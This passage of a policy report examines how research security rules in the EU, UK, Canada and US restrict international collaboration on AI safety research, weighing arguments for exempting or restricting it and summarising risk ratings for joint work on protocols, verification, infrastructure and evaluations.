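Associated countries take part on the same terms as member states unless a call sets different terms, according to the *List of Participating Countries in Horizon Europe*. The exceptions come from Article 22(5) of the Horizon Europe regulation, which lets the Commission limit a call to member states, or to member states and chosen other countries, to protect the EU's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security.

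The Commission uses this power for much of its AI research. The European Research Council's *List of restricted topics in the HE main 2026-2027 WP* (2026) includes these topics:

| Topic | Who may take part |
|---|---|
| EU Frontier AI Initiative, on advanced AI that is safe and computationally efficient | EU, European Economic Area (EEA) and "positively assessed" associated countries |
| Next-generation AI agents | The same |
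| SecureAI, on the security, privacy and robustness of AI models | EU, EEA and all associated countries |
| Towards artificial general intelligence for healthcare | The same |

British and Canadian researchers can join SecureAI, the closest of the four to AI safety science. Association with Horizon Europe is not enough for them to join the frontier initiative, which also requires a further assessment of their country. American institutions are excluded from all four, although American companies build many of the models that such projects would want to study. The power is flexible, however, and the same list opens a topic on data access to every country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies that includes the United States.

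#### Chinese institutions

The restrictions on China have a separate legal basis, Article 22(6). Organisations established in China may not take part in any Innovation Actions, which develop prototypes and test products. They are also excluded from Research and Innovation Actions, which aim at new knowledge, unless the work programme makes an exception. The exceptions mainly cover climate, food, the environment and parts of the social sciences. They do not cover the digital and industrial part of the programme, which contains most of the AI topics.

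The exclusion also covers unpaid partners, subcontractors and organisations that contribute equipment or staff. The Commission may allow exceptions case by case "for justified reasons". In AI, the exclusion is stricter than the NSF's ban, which covers only listed institutions. Neither rule depends on citizenship, so a Chinese citizen employed by a Dutch university can work on a Horizon project.

Universities under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology may not take part in any project under the work programme, even one on climate. Chinese-controlled companies in Europe may not join Innovation Actions in critical technologies, including AI, if the call includes this restriction. UKRO's *Summary of EC Webinar on Novelties in the Implementation Strategy* lists this limit on companies alongside the narrower access to research projects.

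A Chinese university outside that ministry could still join a networking project as an unpaid partner if the call did not exclude it, or join a study of AI policy under the heading of democracy and governance. It would need an exception to join a technical project to build an evaluation.

#### The next programme

The Horizon Europe rules for 2028 to 2034 are still under negotiation. In June 2026 the member states agreed on most of their position, which the Council of the European Union's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026) sets out. The position keeps the principle that an organisation from any country may take part, and adds an article on research security. The Commission could restrict participation where this was "appropriate and duly justified", and in exceptional cases could also set conditions on an organisation's ownership and management. It could reject or terminate projects that broke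 the security rules at any time.

The Council would also allow projects with both civilian and military uses, whereas the current programme funds only civilian applications. If more AI projects had possible military uses, the Commission would have a stronger reason to limit their foreign partners.

The European University Association (EUA, 2026) accepts that research security measures are necessary but wants them to address real risks without needless barriers. It also regrets that the Council does not offer more flexible arrangements for trusted partners. That omission matters most for countries like the United States, which have strong AI laboratories but no association agreement.

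The European Parliament's research committee adopted its position on 10 November and voted to open negotiations, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026). The talks can't start until the full Parliament approves the mandate and the member states settle theirs, including the overall level of funding.

### The United Kingdom

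#### Clearance to do research

Britain screens some foreign researchers before they start work. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) issues a certificate that certain foreign students and researchers need in sensitive fields, as its *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)* explains. The scheme is meant to stop knowledge from reaching programmes for weapons of mass destruction or advanced conventional arms, according to the University of Bath's staff guidance, *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*. Its subject list includes computer science and AI, so it can apply to a safety researcher who has no interest in weapons.

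The certificate requirement depends on nationality, not residence. Citizens of the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Singapore and several other allies are exempt. A dual national needs only one exempt nationality, according to the University of Oxford's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*. A Chinese citizen who has lived in Toronto for 20 years needs a certificate, but would not need one after becoming a Canadian citizen. Since May 2021 the scheme has covered researchers on work, exchange and visitor visas, according to the University of Nottingham's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*. Visitors must have the certificate before they begin research.

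ATAS applies only to employers that also hold a licence to sponsor foreign students, which are mainly universities. It does not apply to people who stay abroad, so a doctoral student in Shanghai can work on a paper with a supervisor in Edinburgh by video call without a certificate, though British export controls still apply to what they share.

UKRI's *Trusted research and innovation* says that the public funder also applies enhanced due diligence to projects it funds in the 17 fields covered by the National Security and Investment Act, including AI. This process reviews risks and does not ban particular countries.

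#### Jobs at the AI Security Institute

AISI is part of the civil service, whose standard nationality rules admit British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and some other Europeans, but not Americans. However, AISI said in its 2025 job advertisements that it might be able to employ people of any nationality, and encouraged them to apply. This is consistent with its having chosen an American to lead its red team.

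Security clearance is the more serious obstacle. The same advertisements required a basic check for every recruit and stated a strong preference for people who could pass a counter-terrorist check. That check normally requires three years of residence in Britain, and higher levels of clearance require longer. An evaluator who has just arrived from Singapore might therefore get the job but have to wait for access to some of the work, possibly for longer than a short secondment would last.

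#### The Alignment Project

AISI's grants for outside researchers are much more open than its own offices. The Alignment Project funds alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act reliably as people intend. fundsforNGOs, a website that lists grants, summarised the conditions of the first round, which closed in September 2025. Universities, nonprofits and companies could apply if they were legal entities registered in their own country and eligible for funding through recognised research channels. Applicants also had to pass due diligence checks. The summary lists no requirement to have a British partner or a particular citizenship.

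The call offered only a little over £15 million, according to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation and one of the backers. Foreign money helped the fund reach its final size.

Applicants came from 42 countries. Cummings (2026) reported in March, in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*, that the 60 winning projects were in only eight. The quality of the applications, the location of established research groups and the due diligence checks could all explain the difference, so it is weak evidence of a hidden preference for allies.

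The project shows that a government can pay for AI safety research abroad without a nationality rule. It may be a poor model for the most sensitive work, because much alignment research doesn't require classified information or hazardous test questions.

### Canada

Canada's Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern has applied since 1 May 2024. It blocks a project only if the project matches both a list of research areas and a list of institutions. The policy covers the three federal research councils and the Canada Foundation for Innovation, which pays for equipment and laboratories, according to the University of Waterloo's *Policy on Sensitive Technology Research & Affiliations of Concern (STRAC)*.

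The first list has 11 categories of sensitive technology. FIPA's *Canada's new research security rules target institutions in China, Iran, Russia* notes that one is AI and big data. The second list names universities, institutes and laboratories linked to military, defence or state security bodies. If a grant application aims to advance a listed technology, nobody working on the funded activities may be affiliated with a listed institution or receive money or other support from one. The Government of Canada's *Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern* adds that applicants must attest that they comply. This duty falls on researchers with a named role in the application, according to the Government of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*.

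Canada's policy is narrower than the NSF's ban because it allows a listed university into a project on a subject such as medieval history, whereas the NSF would exclude that university from a project on any subject. The policy also applies only to current ties (Government of Canada, 2024), so a researcher who has left a listed university is not barred for having worked there.

It is unclear which AI safety research would "advance" AI. A team that runs an existing test on a finished chatbot is using AI and could argue that it does not advance the technology. Inventing a better way to measure what models can do produces new knowledge about machine learning, so a university office would probably treat that work as covered. To be safe, the office might treat both projects as covered.

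The Government of Canada encourages universities to continue their own checks on collaborations in sensitive fields even when no listed institution is involved. Canada's separate security guidelines for research partnerships now use the same list of technologies, according to Toronto Metropolitan University's *Federal Policies*.

### A hypothetical four-country project

In this invented example, a US university, a Chinese university, a Canadian university and a British government institute want to build a shared test of whether AI models give users dangerous biological knowledge. The Chinese university is on both the American and the Canadian lists. The American team has an NSF grant for the work, the Canadian team is applying to a federal research council, and the British institute pays its own staff. The example assumes that the NSF's ban has taken effect as currently drafted.

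| Rule | Step it affects | Effect | If the US university has no federal grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF ban | All joint work with the Chinese university under the grant | Forbids | No longer applies |
| Canadian policy | The Canadian team's grant for the joint work | Forbids | No change |
| US export rules | Sharing unpublished hazardous information | Delays, and may forbid | No change |
| Chinese data rules | Sending hazardous questions out of China | Delays, and may forbid | No change |
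| ATAS | A Chinese researcher's stay at a British university | Delays, and may forbid | No change |
| British security clearance | Access to the institute's sensitive work | Delays, and may forbid | No change |

The project fails before anyone has written a question. The NSF would not let the American team use its grant for joint work with the Chinese university. The Canadian team would have the same problem if its application covered the joint work and officials agreed that the test would advance AI. Neither government would need to show that anything the partners planned to share was dangerous. The American, Canadian and British partners could go ahead without the Chinese university, but they would lose its help with Chinese models and Chinese-language questions.

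If the US university has no federal grant and pays for the work with a private donation, it may agree on a testing method with the Chinese university, exchange overall scores and publish a joint paper, because open research of this kind is normally outside export controls. China's exemption for academic cooperation should cover the scores that the Chinese university sends. The British institute faces no nationality ban on this part of the work either.

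It matters whether the whole university or only this project lacks federal money. The NSF's ban would allow a separately funded project as long as the university's senior NSF researchers took no post or research support from the Chinese side. The Defense Department's ban is riskier because the statute refers to universities that collaborate with listed institutions. A university with large defence contracts might refuse the donation to protect those contracts.

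The Canadian grant would still be a problem. The Canadian team could use private money too, or keep its federal grant for a separate part of the research that didn't involve the Chinese team. In the second case, the university would have to keep careful accounts and defend the separation if an official later asked who had worked on what.

The hazardous questions would remain the hardest part to share, regardless of who funded the work. US export rules generally wouldn't cover questions that the American team drew entirely from published papers. Questions based on unpublished laboratory knowledge could need a licence, which the US government might refuse for a listed Chinese university. China could treat its own team's questions as important data, and Britain and Canada also control exports of technology that could help make biological weapons.

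The partners could avoid most of these controls if each wrote its own hazardous questions to a common specification, tested models at home and exchanged only the scores. However, the scores would be harder to compare. If a Chinese model scored lower in Beijing than an American model did in London, nobody could be sure whether the Chinese model was safer or the Beijing questions were harder.

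## The case for exempting AI safety research and the case for restricting it

Neither the NSF's ban nor the proposed grant rule exempts AI safety research. Whether they should is part of a wider dispute about openness in science, which in the United States is mostly about China. A November 2026 Brookings debate, *Does scientific collaboration with China make America stronger or more vulnerable?*, brought together experts who disagree about how open American science should be to Chinese partners.

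Most people on both sides argue about science in general. Scientific societies defend international collaboration in every field, while the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party wants limits wherever federal research money reaches Chinese defence institutions. Neither argument applies directly to AI safety, because testing a chatbot for dangerous behaviour has little in common with running a particle collider or building a missile.

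### The argument for exemption

Supporters of an exemption argue that AI risks cross borders and that safety findings are more valuable when people in other countries can check and use them. They conclude that governments should exempt safety research from localization rules if the rules stop or deter this sharing and the loss outweighs the gain in security.

#### AI risks cross borders

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic released Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. An attacker could use such a model against a hospital in China as easily as one in the United States. After the release, high-level concern about AI risks grew in both countries, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). The two governments agreed to a new round of AI safety talks after a presidential summit in May.

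Supporters of restriction can accept all of this. Each government could test models at home and warn the other about attacks without letting its university researchers work with the other side. So this premise supports some cooperation, but not necessarily joint research.

#### Safety findings gain value when others can check and use them

The Association for Computing Machinery, the world's largest scientific society in computing, declared in June 2026 that scientific progress depends on global mobility and international collaboration (quoted in Matias, *Protecting Science from Government Intimidation*, 2026). Liu Shaoshan, who directs an AI centre in Shenzhen and used to work in the United States, argues that science relies on exchanging and validating knowledge as well as on discovery. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported his remarks in *Proposed US rule barring China science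 collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026).

Suppose an American team tests a model's safety and finds that it refuses 98 out of 100 dangerous requests. A Chinese team translates the requests and finds that the model refuses only 70. The developer learns of a serious weakness that the American team missed. If a Chinese company then copies an American method for repairing such weaknesses, Americans are safer too, because criminals anywhere can use a Chinese model against them. A country gets no such benefit when a rival copies its missile design, and this is the best reason to treat safety research differently from weapons research.

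But publication already allows most of this checking. The Chinese team can download the American test and run it without a co-author in the United States. The argument for exemption therefore has to rely on cases where publication isn't enough, such as hazardous test questions, unrepaired flaws, and methods that are hard to reproduce from a paper alone. Security officials will be most reluctant to permit collaboration on the first two.

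The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party also doubts that Chinese partners would share their research in return. Its main report on the subject, *Fox in the Henhouse*, says that China restricts foreign access to its largest database of academic papers and limits transparency about methods and data in sensitive fields. If a partner won't reveal how it tested a model, its results are a poor check on anyone else's. But this is a reason to make sharing a condition of collaboration, and a ban would remove the chance to set that condition.

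#### The rules stop or deter sharing

The dispute over banning joint work with listed institutions is about how much permitted work would also disappear. Science and Technology Daily's *NSF's China Entity Ban Risks Undermining Scientific Collaboration* (2026), an article in the newspaper of China's science ministry, predicts a "chilling effect" on projects that involve neither NSF money nor listed partners. It points out that the NSF provides about a quarter of federal support for basic research at American universities, so few universities can risk antagonizing the agency.

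The Chinese government has an obvious interest in this prediction, but scholars elsewhere have similar worries. *Tighter research security has 'chilling effect' on collaboration* (Times Higher Education, 2026) covers a report in which academics criticise heightened security measures. *Can science bridge the US-China trust gap?* (Chen, 2026) reports that researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai want continuous dialogue and clear boundaries between security and development. Clear boundaries would still exclude some projects, but they would reduce over-compliance.

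Matias gives an example of deterrence in a neighbouring field, online safety. In May 2025 the State Department announced a policy of excluding non-citizens who study subjects such as misinformation and content moderation. An early-career computer scientist in the field, whom Matias calls Blake, was about to look for a job. Employers in the field count international talks in hiring decisions, but Blake stayed home and changed research focus. A federal court blocked the policy in July 2026. This is one person's experience of a border policy, not of a grant condition, but it illustrates how a researcher may drop work that no rule directly forbids.

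Supporters of restriction reply that the rules still allow plenty of collaboration. The NSF's ban does not cover every leading Chinese university, and Tsinghua is not on its lists, according to Guancha's *美国科研新规损人不利己，几乎要全面禁止与中国科学家合作* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. The House committee also believes that earlier rules deterred too little. It found about 1,400 papers published between June 2023 and June 2025 that acknowledged Defense Department support and involved Chinese institutions. Fear evidently did not stop researchers from collaborating in those years, although most of that work began before the recent bans.

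#### The loss exceeds the security gain

Some former American officials defend contact with China on security grounds. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said in July 2026 that talks on AI are "how we get visibility into where China is going". Chow reports that Chu also asked whether the United States wanted to lose its ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

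This argument may persuade Washington, but Chinese officials can hear it too, and any who suspect that safety talks are a way to gather intelligence have good reason to send people who know little. Chu was also defending talks between governments, most of which the localization rules allow. Her argument applies to university research only if joint work reveals things that diplomats and published papers do not.

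The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, makes that extension in *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*. It argues that China has become a global leader in science, so blanket limits would cut off American access to Chinese research and visibility into it. Tobin Smith of the Association of American Universities complains in the Global Times article that some members of Congress still think as they did in the Cold War, when the United States led in most fields. "We are no longer the leader in many areas of science," he says. Guancha gives the example of Omar Yaghi, a 2025 Nobel laureate in chemistry whom Tsinghua recently recruited from Berkeley. The NSF's ban would let American grant-holders work with him there, but the proposed grant rule would not.

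Chemistry may be a poor guide to AI safety. An American evaluator needs Chinese colleagues most when testing Chinese models or writing questions in Chinese, and may not need them at all when testing an American model in English. So a ban would harm some projects more than others.

Physicists fear that projects would continue without them. *How Trump's "America First" Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out* (Song, 2026) quotes a comment to OMB by David W. Miller, a University of Chicago physicist who worked on the experiments that found the Higgs boson in 2012. The United States supplied a quarter of the workforce for that discovery. Miller expects such experiments to go on "without American leadership" under the proposed rule. AI testing is much cheaper than a particle collider, so other countries could continue it more easily. But American companies control access to many of the models,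 so a group without American members might have fewer to test.

A country that imposes restrictions can also lose scientists. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* cites Qian Xuesen, a rocket engineer whom the United States suspected of communist sympathies and allowed to leave for China in 1955. He went on to lead the Chinese missile programme. His case is a warning about treating people as suspects, but it is more extreme than a ban on joint papers, which does not expel anybody.

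This last premise is the hardest to test, because governments keep much of the evidence about espionage secret and the losses from restrictions are largely research that never took place. The organisations that defend open science also rarely separate AI safety from other research. Their examples make it plausible that a broad ban on collaboration would do more harm than good, but they do not show this for any particular kind of safety work.

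### The public comments on the grant rule

The proposed grant rule drew nearly 500,000 public comments, according to Song. Global Times reports that The Washington Post analysed 50,000 of them and found that about 88% were negative. If the sample is representative, roughly 440,000 comments opposed the rule.

That opposition is striking, but it is weak evidence of views on foreign partners, since most of the rule concerns other matters. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, for example, warned that research would suffer if priorities changed with every administration, and that the fast-tracked changes would hand "an easy victory to nations like China". Someone could agree with both statements and still want to keep Chinese military universities out of American projects. People who dislike a proposal are also more likely to write to the government about it than people who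 are content with it.

### The argument for restriction

Opponents of an exemption argue that know-how reaches foreign militaries whatever a project is called. Some safety methods also make models more capable, so a project labeled "safety" is not necessarily harmless. Agencies could in theory separate safe projects from dangerous ones, but disclosure systems miss foreign ties, and case-by-case mitigation has failed. They conclude that governments should exclude risky institutions altogether.

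The House Select Committee on China is the main advocate of this view. It accepts that open science has value, but argues that openness depends on trust between partners and that China has "systematically weaponized this openness". Of the 1,400 papers it found, over 700 had partners linked to China's defence research and industry. The committee next looked at the Energy Department. *Containment Breach* (2025) counted about 4,350 papers with Chinese partners over the same two years, of which about 2,200 involved defence-linked institutions.

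#### Know-how travels whatever a project is called

*Fox in the Henhouse* argues that expertise often passes to China through fundamental research, without anyone breaking export controls or secrecy rules. In one of its cases, a Duke University professor helped run a joint laboratory on very fast aircraft with Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has close ties to the Chinese military. The professor had also contributed to research funded by the US Army and Air Force. The report concludes that American know-how in hypersonics, or flight at more than five times the speed of sound, probably ended up in Chinese military programmes.

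The committee infers this from publications, awards and the Chinese partners' other projects, so it has strong evidence of a relationship but weaker evidence of what was transferred through it. It has more direct evidence in another case. According to a document attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, an American professor's 12-year partnership with a university in Wuhan helped China develop materials for advanced weapons. The document praises the partnership, so it may exaggerate the results, but it shows that somebody in China saw military value in open research.

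A ban on co-authorship would not stop Chinese engineers from reading the papers, which are public. The committee is concerned about what partners learn before and around publication, including modelling techniques and the direction of American research. This applies to AI safety too, because a visitor who spends a year with a red team would learn which attacks failed and why, and little of that might appear in the final paper.

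One of the committee's cases is close to AI research. In 2025, researchers at two American and two Chinese universities published a paper on Markov decision processes, which are mathematical descriptions of an agent making a series of choices under uncertainty. One of the Chinese universities, Beihang, has been on a US export blacklist since 2001. The US Navy grant that supported the paper was for planning missions for swarms of autonomous machines. AI safety researchers use the same mathematics to study whether an agent will pursue the goals people intended, so the title of a paper in this area may reveal little about its possible uses.

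The committee also objects to letting researchers classify their own work. Under a 1985 presidential directive, fundamental research should generally remain unrestricted, but the committee calls the directive "outdated". The committee says individual researchers or programme managers often decide what counts as fundamental. Both have an incentive to use the label generously, because researchers want to publish and managers want a wide choice of applicants.

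An exemption for AI safety would also give researchers an incentive to describe other work as safety research. A team that wanted to build more persistent AI agents could call its project research on reliability, and might sincerely believe it. Supporters could reply that a government can limit the exemption to specific activities, such as scoring guidance, incident reports and tests of finished models. That would remove most of the problem, but much of alignment research would not be exempt.

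#### Some safety methods also make models more capable

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example of safety research that also makes AI more capable. Researchers developed it partly to make AI systems do what people want, by training a model on human judgements of its behaviour. Companies then used it to turn raw language models into helpful chatbots, which made the models better behaved and also much more useful, including to militaries. Bucknall and colleagues count a rival's gain in capability among the dangers of collaborating on safety.

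Testing can have a similar effect. A developer can use a hard and accurate test of hacking ability to find out which skills its model lacks, then train the model on similar tasks until the score improves. A safety team would want a low score or strong safeguards, but a military cyber unit might want the highest score possible.

Some safety methods also improve capability, which is reason enough not to exempt everything labeled safety research. It doesn't justify restricting all of it, though. A common format for incident reports, for example, doesn't help anyone build a stronger model. Even when a method does improve capability, a ban on collaboration protects little if the researchers have already published the method.

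#### Disclosure systems miss foreign ties

American agencies rely heavily on researchers to report their foreign posts and funding. According to the House committee, the Defense Department does not scrutinise foreign students on projects it funds unless they are named as key personnel. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office's *Research Security* called for better management of foreign interference at the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research.

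The most extensive data come from *Research Security in U.S. Federally Funded Science*, which Xueying Han of the research technology company Digital Science published in the same month. Han examined more than 3 million publications from 2016 to 2025 that acknowledged US federal support, covering about 1.9 million researchers with American affiliations. She checked the researchers' affiliations against the restricted-entity lists of the United States and its allies.

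Among researchers affiliated with both a restricted entity and an American institution, 48.2% held the American affiliation for 24 months or less. Over the ten years, 14,549 researchers had such short-term affiliations. Short-term visitors are usually recorded under their American host, so existing disclosure processes may miss an earlier post at a restricted laboratory.

The study measures opportunities for harm rather than actual harm. An affiliation cannot show whether a visitor worked on anything sensitive, concealed anything from the host or took anything home. Two years is also a normal length for a visiting post, so a short stay is not suspicious in itself. The figures cover all federally funded science, and a visitor in AI safety may have had access to much more or much less sensitive material than a visitor in botany.

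The problem is also fairly small and has been shrinking. If the 14,549 researchers are the 48.2%, then about 30,000 people had both kinds of affiliation, or 1.6% of the 1.9 million. The share of federally supported publications with a restricted-entity affiliation fell by 30% between 2018 and 2025. Han recommends that institutions screen all researchers consistently, examine sensitive work more closely, and impose cooling-off periods where the risk warrants them, but does not call for broader limits on collaboration. Digital Science has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells screening tools. The House committee's investigation also relied on the company's data.

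Michael Shannon, a former government investigator who works for the risk assessment company IPTalons, puts the rate of missing disclosures much higher, estimating that 75–80% of US-funded researchers with international connections have failed to report something. Physics Today's *US research enterprise seeks to retain leadership while upping security* adds that Shannon considers most of these omissions fixable paperwork errors and 3–5% of them deliberate. His estimate relies on his company's data, so it may not represent researchers in general.

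Poor disclosure is a good reason to improve disclosure but a weaker reason for a ban, because a university that does not know about a visitor's post at a listed laboratory cannot enforce a ban on working with that laboratory's employees. Honest researchers would give up their joint papers, while those who already conceal their ties could keep concealing them. Still, a ban has the advantage that a university can check the institutions named on a paper more easily than it can judge the risks of the work.

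#### Case-by-case mitigation has failed

Mitigation means allowing a risky project to go ahead under conditions. For example, an agency might require a professor to give up a post in China before accepting a grant. The Defense Department introduced a common system for this in June 2023. It prohibited only active participation in a "malign" foreign talent programme, a scheme that recruits experts abroad to obtain their knowledge. Officials could conditionally approve even research with the Chinese military.

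The House committee found that the department rarely checked whether researchers met those conditions. Officials aimed to review about 20% of awards, and they sampled from all awards instead of focusing on the risky ones. Offices did not share their assessments, so the Army might investigate a professor from scratch a year after the Navy had done so. Some security staff could not see their own office's grant records.

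The NSF has reached a similar conclusion about its own policies. In 2024 its chief of research security, Rebecca Keiser, introduced a case-by-case system called TRUST and warned against being "fixated on achieving zero risk", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists. By July 2026 Keiser was the agency's chief of staff, and the NSF had decided that existing policies did not adequately address the risks of restricted entities, according to Steptoe. In Guancha's article, Denis Simon, a China specialist and former executive at Duke Kunshan University, explains the change differently. He believes that the NSF used to weigh the benefits and risks responsibly, but that the political climate no longer allows federal agencies to do this.

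There is strong evidence that Defense Department officials neglected mitigation, but it does not show that mitigation fails when done properly. Many of the faults were also fixable. In December 2025 the Pentagon ordered a shared repository of risk reviews and work on automated vetting, according to the House Select Committee on China's *New Pentagon Research Security Initiatives Announced Following Select Committee Investigations*. The same package barred research funding for companies on the Section 1260H list. Because the department tightened its bans while fixing its reviews, it will be hard to tell whether better reviews alone would have been enough.

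Some observers think reviews were already improving. A contributor to *US Research in Retreat?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, expects dialogue between universities and security agencies to produce more careful judgements, which would reduce the risks of many basic research projects while keeping their benefits. *Balancing Research Security and Openness*, in the same magazine, argues for fair and precise case-by-case reviews instead of a general suspicion that any Chinese citizen might be a spy.

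AI safety may be easier to review than most fields. The House committee's 1,400 papers ranged from alloys to explosives, whereas joint safety projects between federally funded Americans and Chinese institutions are probably few enough for an agency to read every proposal. The agency would need reviewers who know enough about machine learning to recognise when a safety method could also strengthen a model, and it would have to check later that the partners had kept to the approved work.

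## The case for choosing partners and topics by risk

Some researchers think decisions about collaboration should depend on what the partners would share and who they are, rather than on a general exemption for AI safety or a ban on whole institutions. The fullest statement of this view is an April 2025 paper by Bucknall and 21 co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio, the chair of the International AI Safety Report. They assess how risky it would be for rival countries to cooperate on four areas of technical research, but leave the benefits to later work. A low risk rating therefore means that cooperation would be fairly safe, not that it would be worthwhile.

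### Four risks of working with a rival

The earlier list of dangers from this paper is easier to apply with an example of each:

- Joint work might push forward what the best models anywhere can do. A difficult new test, for instance, can become a target that developers everywhere train their models to beat.
- It might help a rival catch up. Telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks. Testers use tricks like this to find the upper limit of a model's ability, and a rival who learned a new one during a joint test could build it into its own models.
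- It might expose secrets. To estimate how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's networks, researchers need detailed knowledge of those networks.
- It might give a hostile partner an opening. Someone with access to a shared computing cluster could use it to build a harmful model.

### When safety research makes models more capable

The risk of capability gains is the hardest to contain, because it can arise even when every partner is honest. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives an example from interpretability, the effort to explain what happens inside a model so that people can judge whether it is safe. In a few cases, interpretability findings have inspired new model designs that were more efficient but no safer. Greater efficiency would help Chinese developers that have too few advanced chips.

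RAND also worries about safety methods that add no capability. China's armed forces might give more dangerous jobs to an AI system that had become safer but was still unreliable, just as drivers with seatbelts and good brakes may drive faster. American officials once withheld locks for nuclear weapons from Pakistan for a similar reason. But this argument also counts against making American military AI safer, unless one assumes that Washington would handle the extra reliability more carefully than Beijing.

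Chinese researchers would probably discover most of these techniques themselves. RAND accepts this but argues that even a few months' lead could matter, especially if progress speeds up.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, suggests a rule of thumb. If a technique would make a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, Americans should probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. The numbers are only illustrative, and there is no agreed scale for safety or capability. The rule still settles some clear cases, such as a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents, which passes easily. A training method that helps a model follow long instructions might not pass.

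*Final Topics for track IIs*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), had already applied this idea to Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts. It recommends sharing methods with low "capabilities externalities", meaning few side effects on what a model can do. One example is anomaly detection, which looks for signs that a model is behaving dangerously.

### Four areas of research

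This table gives the risk ratings from Bucknall and colleagues, with the safest area first.

| Area | Advances the best models | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
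| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Nothing in the table rates above "moderate". The ratings are the authors' judgements, which they support with reasoning and examples rather than measurements. A security official with intelligence about a particular partner might rate the same work differently.

#### Protocols

Protocols are written procedures and best practices, such as company safety frameworks, standards for protecting model weights from theft, and a common definition of "AI incident". They rate lowest in every column because the partners mostly write down what they all already know and don't need access to a model to do it.

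A common definition of an incident would directly help partners exchange information. If one country counts near misses and another counts only actual harm, their totals are not comparable. The partners would also have to agree on which details of an incident to share, and with whom.

The main danger with protocols is political. Countries sometimes use international standards to help their own companies. Bucknall and colleagues cite Chinese efforts at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, but consider such misuse the exception. Partners can also sign the same text and mean different things by it. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, gives the example of Xi Jinping's call in July 2026 for "secure and controllable" AI, which might mean protecting users or protecting Chinese technology from foreign threats.

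#### Verification mechanisms

Verification mechanisms are technical ways to check claims about an AI system or the computers behind it. For example, if a company says it trained a model on a certain dataset, a verification method would let an outsider confirm or refute this. Other methods would check how much computing power a company had used, or whether an AI system had generated an image.

Bucknall and colleagues favour verification because it mostly tests existing claims. Knowing how much computing power a rival used, for example, doesn't teach anyone to build a better model. The partners can also agree in advance which facts to check, as countries did under the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights with approved sensors.

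Joint development also makes each side more likely to trust the resulting method, because it helped design it. If localization rules forced American researchers to develop verification tools alone, China would have good reason to reject those tools.

Checking still carries risks. An inspector who visits a data centre to count chips will also see its security systems. A partner could hide a flaw in the verification software and later use it to fake compliance. The proposed remedy is to develop the software in public and pay people to find flaws, which would be hard to do under a rule that kept the project secret.

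#### Infrastructure

Infrastructure covers the shared tools of safety research. Software for running tests, such as AISI's Inspect, carries little risk. A shared computing cluster carries more, because a partner could misuse it, tamper with it or learn about the national systems connected to it. But misuse is easier to notice on a shared cluster than in a partner's own laboratory.

#### Evaluations

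Evaluations include red-teaming, standard sets of test questions, and experiments on whether a model helps people carry out dangerous tasks. The risk of collaborating on an evaluation depends mostly on its subject and on how closely the partners work together. Testing a chatbot for false or biased answers need not reveal any secrets, but testing its hacking ability might. Writing test questions together gives a hostile partner few opportunities to do harm, while testing a model together may require privileged access to it.

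Bucknall and colleagues see particular value in rivals working together to test models in several languages, which requires people who know each language and culture. They also consider basic research on what makes a test reliable to be fairly safe for rivals to do together.

### Tests for weapons-related abilities

Tests of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber abilities are the main exception. Writing one takes specialist knowledge, and a joint project could pass that knowledge to the partner. A good biological test has to distinguish useful help from harmless textbook facts, so its authors need to know which steps an attacker would find hard, and their answer key records that knowledge.

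A state that wanted a model to help design weapons could also use the test to measure its progress. Early trials suggest that testers can keep their questions private inside secure computing environments, but their partners would still have to trust a test they could not fully inspect.

Kimmel's expert poll seems to support the opposite view. Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six people involved in Track II or AI safety work to rate 12 topics for a US–China dialogue on how feasible and how valuable progress would be. Weapons-related threats and biosecurity controls on models ranked near the top on the two measures combined. The former officials were much less hopeful overall. They gave only two topics better than even odds of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk and using new models to repair open-source software.

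The poll is very small, and Kimmel found the participants through professional contacts and referrals. It also measures something different from the Bucknall ratings, since a subject can be urgent and suitable for diplomats while its technical details remain too dangerous for a joint laboratory project. For example, two governments can warn each other that terrorists are using AI to plan a chemical attack without exchanging any test questions.

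MacCarthy's *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* is more ambitious and suggests that the two countries could share the best ways of red-teaming models for biological and chemical risks. They might manage this by discussing how to choose testers and grade answers without sharing successful attacks. But a good testing method may itself include a technique for getting more capability out of a model. Sheehan sensibly suggests that the two sides discuss their general approach to testing if technical exchanges prove too risky.

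### Lists of institutions and lists of topics

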